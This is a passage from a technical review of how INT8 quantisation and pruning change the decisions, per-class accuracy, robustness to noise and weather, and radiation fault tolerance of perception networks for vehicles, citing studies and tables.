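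The other five were drones for which the detector chose a higher-scoring box over a good one. If an engineer made the same count before and after quantisation, a rise in the first group would suggest lower scores, which a new threshold may fix. A rise in the last group would mean the converted network no longer responds to those objects. The drone study did not involve quantisation, so its percentages cannot be used to predict the effect of conversion.

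Better conversion methods reduce the need for a new threshold. In *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines*, INT8 classifiers produced by quantisation-aware training had nearly the same precision-recall curves as the FP32 originals and did not drift towards either class. These classifiers label objects that a detector has already found, which is easier than finding them.

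*QuantV2X* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quantises cooperative perception, in which vehicles and roadside units share what their sensors detect. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the system kept up to 99.8% of the full-precision accuracy. It adds two corrections to the step that combines the units' data. One keeps the combined data close to what the full-precision network produces, and in the paper's example images it leaves fewer false alarms than plain conversion. The other keeps the final boxes close to the original ones and gives higher scores and better positions. Plain conversion had therefore added false alarms and weakened scores in those examples, although a few images can't show how often this happens. With computing and transmission delays included, the quantised system scored 9.5 points higher than the full-precision one at an overlap threshold of 0.3, because its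 results arrived sooner.

Resetting the threshold requires labelled images, and the choice of images matters. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies that set a threshold for each class once, using ordinary validation images, and then applied it to data from different conditions. Neither method guarantees a miss rate in the new conditions, and one detector's errors there were mostly missed objects. Likewise, resetting an INT8 detector's threshold on clear daytime images does not guarantee its miss rate in other conditions.

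### Detections that persist while tracks break

Sparse4D is a network that combines the views of several fixed cameras to find objects in 3D, and it keeps a memory of each object from frame to frame. In *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking*, Anderson, Silva and colleagues (2026) converted different parts of Sparse4D to INT8 and left the rest in FP16. They tested it on 100 seconds of one synthetic warehouse scene with people, forklifts and robots.

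The two measures are Higher Order Tracking Accuracy (HOTA) and average track duration. HOTA combines how well the system detects objects with how well it keeps their identities, averaged over all classes. Average track duration, which covers only people, is the mean length of an unbroken run in which one identity stays matched to a real person.

Converting the layers that extract and combine image features to INT8 raised speed from 28.2 to 36.1 frames per second and HOTA, a measure of tracking accuracy, from 47.0% to 47.8%. However, the average track duration for people fell from 60.0 seconds to 12.3. An engineer who checked only speed and HOTA would have chosen the INT8 version without noticing this drop.

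The two results are compatible because a single lost frame splits a run. If the system follows a person for 60 seconds and loses the match for one frame four times, it produces five runs averaging just under 12 seconds. The person is detected in more than 99% of the frames, so a score built mainly from frame-by-frame matches barely changes. HOTA also averages people with slower or stationary objects, whose tracks seldom break.

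The effect of a broken run of detections depends on the downstream software. If the system resumes the same identity after one frame, little is lost, but if it assigns a new one, a planner may have to estimate the person's speed from scratch. Something close to this happened in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's movement history each time her label changed.

The average track duration of 12.3 seconds is uncertain, because much of the variation between versions seems to be chance, as one would expect from a single short scene. Converting only the first group of feature layers gave 75.0 seconds, longer than with the original model. Converting three groups gave 42.7 seconds and four gave 74.8, and adding the layers that combine the features then brought it down to 12.3. The frames for range calibration also came from the same warehouse, which would normally favour the converted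 versions. Converting the attention layers, which relate objects to one another and to the images, clearly made tracking worse. HOTA fell to 35.2% and track duration to 5.7 seconds, and the system ran slower than with those layers in FP16.

In a separate test, Anderson and colleagues retrained Sparse4D so that part of it computed in 8-bit floating point, which cut the delay per frame from 24 to 16 milliseconds. Boxes with scores above 0.95 stayed in place from one frame to the next, but the model gave every object a new identity in each frame, even those standing still. The researchers suspect that the remembered objects no longer match the features extracted from the new frame. They found the fault by looking at consecutive frames, and single-frame recall or precision would not have revealed it.

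All of this comes from a simulated warehouse. Cameras at a road junction have a similar job and layout, but traffic moves faster and the scenes are more varied.

### Which objects go missing?

Results by distance are rare for driving data. *LiDAR-PTQ* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports them for CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, on Waymo's public dataset. The table shows the detector's average precision for vehicles, in a version that also accounts for the direction each vehicle faces, before and after plain conversion to INT8.

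| Distance | FP32 | INT8, min–max range | Loss | INT8, entropy range | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 m | 88.77 | 87.14 | 1.8% | 60.03 | 32.4% |
| 30–50 m | 65.23 | 57.49 | 11.9% | 22.46 | 65.6% |
| Over 50 m | 38.09 | 22.98 | 39.7% | 5.90 | 84.5% |

Detection of distant vehicles suffers most with either method of range calibration. Zhou and colleagues explain that the numbers representing a point grow with its distance from the car. About 90% of the detector's grid is empty, so entropy calibration sets a narrow range to fit the zeros and clips the large values, many of which describe distant objects. Min–max calibration keeps those values but rounds more coarsely, and distant vehicles already return few laser points.

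At 60 mph, a car braking hard at 7 m/s² needs about 51 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. The distance band with the worst losses therefore includes vehicles that a car on a fast road must already have detected. An average over all distances understates these losses because it includes nearby vehicles, where losses are smaller.

Zhou and colleagues' method restores the detector's overall score almost to its FP32 level without using labelled data. It searches for a better step size, chooses whether to round each weight up or down, and tunes the quantised network to match the original's output where the original detected objects with high confidence. Objects with low scores in the original have less influence on this tuning, or none, and they are the most likely to fall below a confidence threshold.

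Results conflict on which classes quantisation harms most. In the same study, vehicles lost 15% of their score and pedestrians 9% with min–max calibration, but vehicles lost 55% and pedestrians 78% with entropy calibration. Pedestrians and cyclists fared far worse than cars in PointPillars, and Seo and colleagues found larger losses for people than for helmets on construction sites. Which class suffers most seems to depend on the detector and the range calibration as much as on the class itself, so an engineer can't assume that a method safe for cars is safe for pedestrians.

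The evidence on object size comes from aerial images. *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026), which concerns detectors that compute entirely in integers, reports that performance dropped most for small objects at every model size, and that retraining recovered less of the loss for small objects than for larger ones. Jafari and colleagues report the INT8 recall of their drone-mounted person detector by the person's height in the image: 0.80 for 32 to 72 pixels, 0.73 for 20 to 32, and 0.59 for 12 to 20. Small people are harder to detect in any number format, so without the same breakdown for the FP32 version, these figures do not show how much of the difference is due to quantisation.

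## Can accuracy stay the same while individual decisions change?

Recall and mAP are aggregate measures, so they can show whether a converted network misses more objects but not whether it misses the same ones. Researchers have compared individual answers mainly in image classification, where a converted network can be right as often as the original and still answer differently on several images in every hundred. An input on which the compressed model and the original disagree is called a decision flip.

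Average accuracy can hide changed predictions, or flips, because new errors and corrected errors cancel. The table shows this for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, after conversion to INT8 with ONNX Runtime, a common program for running trained networks. The counts of 114 and 102 come from *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026), and the other two follow from the paper's flip rate.

| Original | INT8 version | Images | Effect on accuracy |
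|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 114 | −1.45 points |
| Wrong | Right | 102 | +1.30 points |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different label | about 104 | None |
| Same label as the INT8 version | Same label as the original | about 7,534 | None |

The network changed its answer on 4.07% of 7,854 images, but its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points, because 114 answers went from right to wrong and 102 went from wrong to right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which is about replacing a model with a newer one, calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate here is 1.45%, almost ten times the drop in accuracy.

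### One network, four converters

A converter is software that turns a trained network into a file for particular hardware. Rane converted five public networks using the documented settings of four converters: ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT. Four of the networks classify images, and one labels sentences as positive or negative. The images came from 20 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the text consisted of 1,938 sentences. Rane fixed the claims and pass marks before the main runs.

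Rane first checked whether the measurement itself caused flips. Rerunning the original network reproduced its outputs bit for bit, and changing the batch size or moving from a processor to a graphics card changed no decisions. All 34 strict FP32 conversions also reproduced every decision. By the rule of three, no flips in 7,854 images means a flip rate below about 0.04%. Strict conversion was necessary because TensorRT's default settings allow a shortened 32-bit format, which flipped nine decisions of MobileNetV3, a small classifier designed for phones. Conversion to FP16 flipped at most 0.33% of decisions.

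INT8 flipped far more decisions. The table shows some of the image results. Its last column compares two INT8 builds that the same converter made, each from a different sample of 256 calibration images.

| Network | Converter | Decisions flipped | Change in accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two calibration samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | 3.44% |
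| ResNet-50 | ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 | 1.73% |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | 1.60% |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 | 4.16% |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 | 6.57% |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 | 9.33% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 | 12.55% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 | 93.54% |

Of the 14 conversions for images, only those in the first four rows kept accuracy within one point of the original by Rane's statistical test. An ordinary accuracy check would have passed these four and rejected the other ten.

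The calibration column matters because engineers choose the calibration sample. If a manufacturer repeats a conversion with new calibration images, accuracy may stay the same while a few percent of decisions change again. Rane used only two samples per conversion, so the flip rate of any single build could be off by about as much as the last column shows.

These flips had no single source, whereas most of the accuracy loss in PointPillars came from one layer. Rane kept one type of operation at a time in floating point and counted how many flips disappeared. For ResNet-50, keeping the additions that join two branches of the network in floating point removed the most flips, 61%. Changing only the calibration sample removed 41%.

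### Where the flips fall

For one photograph, the original ResNet-50 assigns a probability of 0.14 to golden retriever and 0.12 to cocker spaniel. After conversion with LiteRT, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.16. The gap between the two highest probabilities is called the margin, and when it is small, a slight disturbance can change the answer.

Rane tested how well the original network's margin predicts flips. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. On ResNet-50, the score was between 0.90 and 0.97, depending on the converter. On DeiT tiny, 84% of LiteRT's flips were among the 10% of images with the smallest margins.

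Rane predicted a score of at least 0.85 for every INT8 conversion of an image network, but the score fell as low as 0.68 on MobileNetV3 and 0.63 on EfficientNet-B0. Rane also predicted that any two converters would flip the same images at least three times as often as chance, and this failed on the same two mobile networks. Their conversions flipped so many images that some were ones the original network was sure of. The margin therefore indicates which decisions a good conversion will change, but not what a broken one will do. Roadside cabinets and cars often need small, efficient networks, so this failure matters for transportation systems as well as phones.

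Even so, 200 images were enough to detect every image conversion that flipped at least 0.5% of decisions. Before converting any models, Rane chose the 200 of 2,000 training images with the smallest margins, and flagged a conversion if any of the 200 answers changed. This probe set detected all 40 such conversions, including those of the mobile networks, and a matching set of sentences detected all six such text conversions. The probe set flagged none of the 35 FP32 conversions that flipped no decisions. A set of 200 random images detected 38 of the 40. LiteRT's INT8 version of ResNet-50 changed the answers for 51 of the 200 small-margin images, compared with 10 of the random images.

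The alarm is too sensitive to separate an acceptable INT8 conversion from a bad one, since every INT8 image conversion in the main comparison flipped more than 2% of decisions. The number of changed probes is more informative because it ranked the conversions in almost the same order as the full set of images did. A release test could use road images on which the model's decision is close, though Rane's images are mostly photographs of everyday objects and dogs.

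### The same file on two chips

The same model file can also produce different decisions on different chips. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, a study from the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, Shin (2026) ran one INT8 file of ResNet-50 on several processors and compared their answers on 1,000 images. The FP32 version gave identical answers on every pair of processors, but the INT8 version did so on only one pair, whose software used the same low-level integer routine. On the other four pairs, 35 to 42 answers differed. For example, the graphics processor and the main processor of the same type of Nvidia Jetson board disagreed on 39 images, although their accuracies were similar, at 76.2% and 75.0%.

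The disagreements arise in the last stage of the integer arithmetic, where routines differ in how they rescale and round the 32-bit total back to 8 bits. Shin tried restricting every quantisation step size to a power of two, which should reduce the rescaling to a bit shift. On the pair tested, the number of images with disagreements rose from 42 to 81 with one way of rounding the step sizes and to 131 with another.

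Disagreement between processors is a problem for vehicles that run a network on two different computers and compare the answers to detect a fault. Designers choose different processors so that one defect does not affect both, but different processors usually have different integer routines. With INT8, they could disagree on about 4% of inputs even when neither is faulty, and a comparison loose enough to ignore these disagreements might also miss a real fault. The 4% comes from one classifier and a single unit of each device, so a vehicle's rate could be quite different.

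### What pruned networks forget

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, first argued for looking beyond average accuracy in this way. They worked mainly on magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. The software does this in steps during training so the remaining weights can adapt. Removed weights still receive updates and can return if they grow. At 90% pruning, one weight in ten is left.

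Two unpruned networks that start training from different random numbers also disagree on some images. To separate this variation from the effect of pruning, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and 30 without pruning.

They then tested each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To remove the general decline in accuracy, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on the class. This gave 30 numbers for the pruned networks and 30 for the unpruned ones. They used Welch's t-test to estimate how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if pruning had no particular effect on that class, and counted the class as affected if the probability was 5% or less.

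An image counts as a "pruning identified exemplar" if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differs from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones.

| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images with a different most common answer, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
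| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| FP16 | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Fixed-point INT8 | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

A thousand tests at the 5% level produce about 50 positive results by chance. The 58 affected classes for FP16 are therefore close to what chance alone would produce, and perhaps 70 of the 119 for INT8 are real. The 637 at 90% pruning can't be chance, but accuracy also fell by four points there, which an ordinary accuracy check would reveal. The result at 50% pruning is more troubling because 170 classes were affected while accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Some classes improved with pruning, but on average their gains were much smaller than the losses in the classes that got worse.

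The image counts need a similar correction. FP16 barely changes a network, yet it appears to have changed the predictions for 2,019 images, so two groups of separately trained networks probably disagree on around 2,000 images normally. The INT8 count is barely higher. This does not contradict Rane, because taking the most common answer of 30 networks averages out flips that fall on different images in each network. A vehicle runs a single network, so Rane's comparison of one network with its own conversion is closer to real use.

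### What later work confirmed

Other studies have confirmed that pruning harms some classes more than others. In *Prune Responsibly* (2020), classes with few training examples and visually complex classes lost the most accuracy, after allowing for the overall level of pruning. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) attributes the differences between groups to the slope and curvature of each group's error as the weights change.

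In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The rate at which the networks wrongly labelled men as blond rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, a relative increase of 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for everyone else. The rate at which they missed blond hair rose by a relative 8% for men and 40% for everyone else, although the networks already missed most blond men before pruning.

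Careful pruning avoids much of the damage. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) used the same collection of faces but trained for longer and ranked weights across the whole network instead of within each layer. They removed 90% to 95% of the weights without a significant increase in bias, which grew clearly only beyond that. The images whose answers changed were again mostly ones on which the original network had low confidence. Pruned networks also predicted the rarer answer for each attribute less often, much as quantised detectors report fewer objects. Resetting the thresholds removed almost all the added bias at up to 90% pruning.

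Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, tried to keep accuracy losses even across groups by limiting, during training, how far any group's loss could exceed the average. The limits held on the training images, but on new images neither their method nor the others they tested reduced the unevenness. Equal losses across groups in training therefore do not guarantee equal losses on the road.

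The evidence on quantisation is more mixed. *You Never Know* (2024) quantised CLIP, a family of models that link images with text, and found that accuracy generally held up but the effects on demographic groups had no consistent direction. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested 4-bit models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. Quantisation barely affected accuracy and flipped 265 of 9,000 answers, but it also shifted the scores behind answers that stayed the same. If the same happened in a detector, a pedestrian's score could lose most of its margin above the detection threshold while the pedestrian was still detected.

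Flips have also become a standard measure for compressed language models. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit quantisation mainly degraded answers that already had low confidence in the original model.

### Rare road users

Cars dominate driving datasets, and cyclists and motorcyclists are rare in them, so the findings on rare classes are a concern for anyone pruning a road detector. In *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Cygert and Czyżewski (2021) used the BDD100K dataset to measure the effect of pruning. They removed 70% of the filters from Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes image regions and then classifies them. The table shows the mean average precision of five trained models. In the rebalanced version, mistakes on rare classes counted for more during training.

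| Class | Original | Pruned | Relative loss | Pruned and rebalanced | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.408 | 0.388 | 5% | 0.389 | 5% |
| Person | 0.318 | 0.266 | 16% | 0.276 | 13% |
| Rider | 0.256 | 0.193 | 25% | 0.222 | 13% |
| Bicycle | 0.221 | 0.163 | 26% | 0.185 | 16% |
| Motorcycle | 0.218 | 0.150 | 31% | 0.179 | 18% |

Motorcycles lost six times as large a share of their score as cars. Rarity probably explains only part of this difference, because people are common in the images and still lost three times as much as cars. Small or partly hidden objects are also harder to detect. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 27 cities, mostly German, riders lost only about 2% and trains lost the most. Rebalancing helped the pruned detector more than the unpruned one and did not lower the score for cars.

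These are benchmark results for heavy pruning, without quantisation, and class averages can't show which riders the pruned detector lost.

### Flips in a detector

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its choice stays the same if conversion lowers all the scores by the same amount. A detector compares each score with a fixed threshold, so the same shift turns detections into misses and hardly ever the reverse. Its changed decisions therefore need not cancel out. In the satellite study by Goudemant and colleagues, the INT8 detector missed 127 more ships than the original, so it missed at least 127 that the original had found. It may have missed more of those and found others that the original had missed, but we can't tell from the totals.

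Road-detector studies also don't report which individual detections change after compression. Karjol and Hanna report mAP separately for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but finding out which objects their INT8 detectors lost would require comparing each detector's boxes before and after quantization, object by object.

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition*, come closer to counting decisions on the road. Their system finds speed-limit signs and passes each one to a small classifier that reads the number. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the classifier was as accurate as in FP32, at 90.5%. They also compared a detailed integer simulation of the classifier with the software that runs the network, and the two chose the same class on all 9,850 test images. Because both are integer versions,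 this check does not show whether the integer and FP32 versions misread the same signs. Rane's results suggest that they probably differ on some.

### Are flips on ambiguous images harmless?

Hooker and colleagues' data partly support the view that these flips matter little because they mostly affect images on which the original network was close to guessing. The unpruned network was right on only 39.81% of the images whose answer changed at 90% pruning, compared with 76.75% of all images. The researchers also asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without telling them which answers had changed. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images whose answer changed and 9% of the others, and 59% of the first group showed several objects, compared with 40% of the second. If a photograph contains both a canoe and a paddle, it hardly matters which one the network names.

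But low confidence has more than one cause. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which 20% of the images had wrong labels and another 20% were correctly labelled but unusual. After ordinary training, the network had the same low range of confidence in both groups. When the researchers repeatedly showed it altered copies of the images it was least sure of, its confidence in the unusual images rose, while its confidence in the mislabelled ones stayed low. A network may therefore be unsure about an image because the answer is unclear, or because it has seen too few like it. The second cause applies to a person in a wheelchair at dusk, who is clearly on the road but looks unlike most of the training images. The experiment used tiny pictures of animals and objects and no compression, so it supports the distinction but doesn't show how many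 of the decisions that change under compression have each cause.

The consequences of an error also differ. Mistaking a retriever for a spaniel harms nobody, but a detector omits a pedestrian whose score drops just below the threshold. Most pedestrians are ambiguous at first, when they are far away and cover few pixels. If conversion delays the first detection by ten frames at 30 frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels another 4.6 metres before it can respond.

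The objection is strongest when a conversion's new errors and corrections nearly cancel. If it introduces 114 errors and corrects 102 of similar seriousness, the total risk has barely changed, and a regulator concerned only with the number of crashes would have little reason to care which images are involved. Engineers would still care, because they can no longer rely on tests of the original model. Suppose the original stopped in all of 1,000 staged encounters with pedestrians, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the converted model turned right decisions into wrong ones in 1.45% of encounters, as ResNet-50 did for images, it would fail in about 14 of those 1,000.

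## Are compressed models more fragile under noise, bad weather and hardware faults?

Engineers usually compare a converted network with its original on clean images and working hardware. Cameras on the road also produce grainy, blurred and foggy images, and a stray particle can change a number in a computer's memory. Converting a detector to INT8 tends to increase the accuracy it loses on noisy images but adds little to the loss on blurred ones. Under radiation, an INT8 network can be more reliable than its FP32 original.

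### Noise, blur and compressed images

Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) quantized five sizes of the YOLO12 detector in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*. They tested every version on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and on copies damaged with random noise, blur, low contrast or heavy JPEG compression. Low noise typically shifts a pixel's brightness by 10 to 30 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, and medium noise by 35 to 55.

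The table gives each version's mAP@0.5:0.95 on clean images, then the percentage of that score it lost on damaged images. Each cell lists FP32 first and INT8 second.

| Model size | Clean mAP | Lost, low noise | Lost, medium noise | Lost, medium blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.405 / 0.333 | 24.5% / 29.4% | 59.3% / 60.6% | 13.1% / 13.2% |
| Small | 0.476 / 0.411 | 18.5% / 23.6% | 47.1% / 47.7% | 12.4% / 11.5% |
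| Medium | 0.523 / 0.485 | 13.3% / 17.2% | 31.6% / 36.1% | 12.3% / 11.0% |
| Large | 0.535 / 0.508 | 12.0% / 18.4% | 29.7% / 30.0% | 11.6% / 11.7% |
| Extra-large | 0.551 / 0.520 | 11.1% / 12.5% | 27.2% / 34.7% | 11.9% / 15.1% |

Under low noise, INT8 models lost a larger share of their accuracy than FP32 models at every size. Under blur, the two lost similar shares, except in the extra-large model. Low contrast, JPEG compression and light blur mostly reduced accuracy by less than 2% in any number format.

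The percentages can mislead because each version's loss is measured against its own clean score. In the nano model, low noise lowered the FP32 score from 0.405 to 0.306 and the INT8 score from 0.333 to 0.235. Both lost about 0.1, so the gap between them stayed at 0.07. INT8 lost a larger share only because its clean score was lower. In the large model, the gap doubled from 0.027 to 0.056, so noise did increase the loss from quantisation.

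Clipping is one possible cause, because noise can push some activations beyond the range engineers chose using clean images. Noise also lowers the scores of real objects, so a small rounding error is more likely to push them below the detection threshold. Karimov and colleagues did not test either explanation and recommend a layer-by-layer study of noise.

*RobustMQ* (2023) reports that quantised image classifiers are also more vulnerable than floating-point ones to natural image damage, based on a comparison of four network designs, three quantisation methods and four bit widths. Using more bits reduced this vulnerability. Of 15 kinds of damage, impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, did the most harm to three of the four designs.

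### Which numbers did "dynamic" quantisation change?

Karimov and colleagues also tested a dynamic 8-bit version of each model, made with ONNX Runtime. Its scores on clean images match FP32's to four decimal places at all five sizes, and its losses on damaged images match to a tenth of a percentage point. Rounding every weight to one of 256 values should change at least the last digit somewhere, as even FP16, a much gentler conversion, did at every size.

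They describe the method as targeting the weights of operations such as convolutions. Exact agreement suggests that the software converted few or no layers, or that the test ran the original model by mistake. Comparing file sizes, or the raw outputs for one image, would distinguish these cases. Until someone does so, the result is not evidence that 8-bit weights cause no loss.

### Calibrating with damaged images

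Adding noisy images to the calibration set might help if clean images alone produce ranges that are too narrow for noisy scenes. Karimov and colleagues calibrated each INT8 model twice, once with 1,000 clean images and once with 1,000 images, half of them damaged.

The results barely changed for the nano and small models. The large model's loss under low noise fell from 18.4% to 12.9%, while the medium model's rose from 17.2% to 22.0%. Every other result for these two models changed by at most 0.1 points. A real change in the ranges would probably have affected several results at once, so these two isolated changes look more like measurement or transcription errors than effects of calibration.

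With the mixed images, the extra-large model improved only under medium noise, where its score rose from 0.340 to 0.362. The two versions tied at 0.455 under low noise and at 0.442 under blur, and the clean score fell from 0.520 to 0.503. The percentage losses make the gain appear larger because they are relative to that lower clean score. They fell from 12.5% to 9.6% under low noise and from 34.7% to 28.1% under medium noise. Using the mixed images therefore gives up 0.017 on clean images to gain 0.022 on very noisy ones, which makes sense only for a camera that often produces such images.

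### Fog, rain, snow and night

Artificial noise does not reproduce weather well, because fog hides distant objects completely and wet roads add reflections. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, which contains real driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The largest drop in mAP@0.5 was 62.9%, at night. DETR did worst overall, keeping 69% of its clear-weather score on average.

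They attribute the drops solely to the conditions, but the two datasets also come from different countries and cameras, which probably explains part of the loss. Their finding that buses are affected most rests on only 23 buses in the fog images and 57 at night.

Mahin and colleagues did not test quantised versions of their five detectors. Converting these to INT8 and rerunning the same images would take little extra work and would show directly whether quantisation makes the detectors more vulnerable to bad weather. There is no public comparison of FP32 and INT8 versions of the same road detector in real fog, rain or snow.

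In one test of pruning, Cygert and Czyżewski trained pedestrian detectors on daytime images from European cities and tested them on real day and night images. Pruned detectors scored lower than unpruned ones by a similar margin in both conditions, so pruning did not make the detectors noticeably more sensitive to darkness.

The closest comparison for INT8 comes from wildlife cameras. *Sustainable Hierarchical Networking for Extreme-Edge AI-Based Wildlife Monitoring in Resource-Constrained Environments* describes a medium-sized YOLOv8 detector for deer, wild boar and wolves. Conversion to INT8 lowered its mAP@0.5 by 1.8 points on daytime images (92.7% to 90.9%) and by 3.4 points on night images (91.8% to 88.4%). The paper attributes the larger drop at night to low contrast, but low contrast did little harm in the YOLO12 tests. Real night images also contain sensor noise, which may be the better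 explanation. With only 1,000 test images, chance could account for some of the difference between day and night.

Roadside detectors are already less accurate at night, which leaves less margin for any loss from compression. In *Real-Time Low-Cost Traffic Monitoring Based on Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks*, which concerns traffic counts for noise modelling, all the full-size models did worse at night. Motorcycles were the hardest class. The best model scored 92.3% for them on mAP@0.5 but only 64.5% on mAP@0.5:0.95, so it found most motorcycles but drew imprecise boxes around them.

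### Images altered to deceive

An attacker can also alter an image deliberately to make a network fail. Quantisation seems to help a little against such attacks. *RobustMQ* reports that quantised classifiers resisted them better than floating-point ones, and that resistance increased as the number of bits fell, the opposite of the pattern for natural damage. Some of this resistance may be only apparent, because rounding can hide the information an attacker uses to find a harmful change without removing the weakness. The tests also did not cover road detectors, so an engineer should not count INT8 as a defence against the stickers that Pavlitska and colleagues consider.

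### How one flipped bit changes a number

Cosmic rays produce neutrons that can flip a bit in a memory chip from 0 to 1 or back. Low voltage and ageing can do the same, and attackers can flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The damage depends on the number format and on which bit flips.

An FP32 number has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The exponent sets the scale, so flipping its highest bit multiplies or divides the number by 2¹²⁸. An INT8 number has no exponent. Its sign bit stands for −128 steps, and each of the other seven bits stands for a fixed amount between 1 and 64 steps. The table starts from a weight of 0.1, stored in INT8 as the integer 10 with a step of 0.01.

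| Bit that flips | FP32 weight of 0.1 becomes | INT8 weight of 0.1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.1, less about 7 billionths | 0.11 |
| Highest below the sign | 3.4 × 10³⁷ | 0.74 |
| Sign | −0.1 | −1.18 |

Most bit flips in the FP32 number barely change its value, but one is catastrophic. In INT8, every flip changes the value noticeably, but none can move it outside the range from −1.28 to 1.27. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) calls the INT8 scaling factor a "natural shock absorber" because it keeps one flipped bit from dominating a layer.

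Flipping the highest exponent bit of an FP32 number between 1 and 2 turns the number into NaN ("not a number"), a code for an invalid result. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so the error spreads through the rest of the network.

### Neutron beams and programmable chips

Natural neutrons are too rare for a practical test, so researchers put chips in a particle beam. For *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability* (2021), Libano, Rech and colleagues used a beam at Los Alamos for about 64 hours, equivalent to some three million years of natural exposure at sea level. They tested a small network that reads handwritten digits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable circuits. An FPGA keeps its circuit layout in memory, so a flipped bit can change the circuit as well as the data.

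The FP32, FP16 and INT8 versions were all 95% accurate. INT8 completed over six times as many runs without a fault as FP32, partly because it used 64% less of the chip, which left less area for neutrons to hit, and partly because each run was shorter.

Many faults changed the network's raw outputs but left the predicted digit correct. Libano and colleagues call a fault critical if it changed the predicted digit. The last column below is the product of the first two figures for each version, divided by the same product for FP32.

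| Version | Chance that a neutron corrupts the output, relative to FP32 | Share of corrupted outputs with the wrong digit | Wrong digits per neutron, relative to FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 7% | 1 |
| FP16 | 0.78 | about 18% | about 2 |
| INT8 | 0.28 | about 15% | about 0.6 |

FP16 barely affects benchmark scores, but in this experiment it produced about twice as many wrong digits per neutron as FP32. Libano and colleagues explain that bit flips do the most damage in the sign and exponent bits, which make up 6 of the 16 bits in FP16 but only 9 of the 32 in FP32.

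The sixfold advantage of INT8 would also be smaller in a vehicle. A camera delivers the same number of frames per hour however fast the network runs, and all the faults in the beam test persisted from one run to the next, so the chance that a neutron corrupts the circuit matters more per hour of driving than the length of a run. On that basis, INT8 would have about 3.6 times fewer corrupted outputs than FP32 and about 1.7 times fewer wrong answers. The researchers also acknowledge that the digit reader they tested is far simpler than a road detector.

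An earlier study by Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2020), *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation on the Reliability*, went below 8 bits. They restricted the weights in a digit reader's convolutional layers to −1 and +1 and left the remaining layers in full precision. They injected about 11 million faults through software, rather than using a radiation beam, and combined the results with the manufacturer's neutron data. They estimated that the binary design was 39% less sensitive to radiation, but that the share of errors that changed the predicted digit rose from 26% to 38%. Together these figures mean only about 11% fewer wrong digits per neutron.

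The binary network's drop in accuracy from 93% to 88% mattered far more than the effect of radiation. Even without neutrons, it would misread a digit about once in eight images, compared with once in 14 for the original, so ordinary errors far outnumber radiation errors at sea level. A persistent hardware fault is different because it can produce the same error in every frame until the system reloads its memory, and a tracker cannot bridge a gap in detections that lasts that long.

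### Bit flips in driving networks

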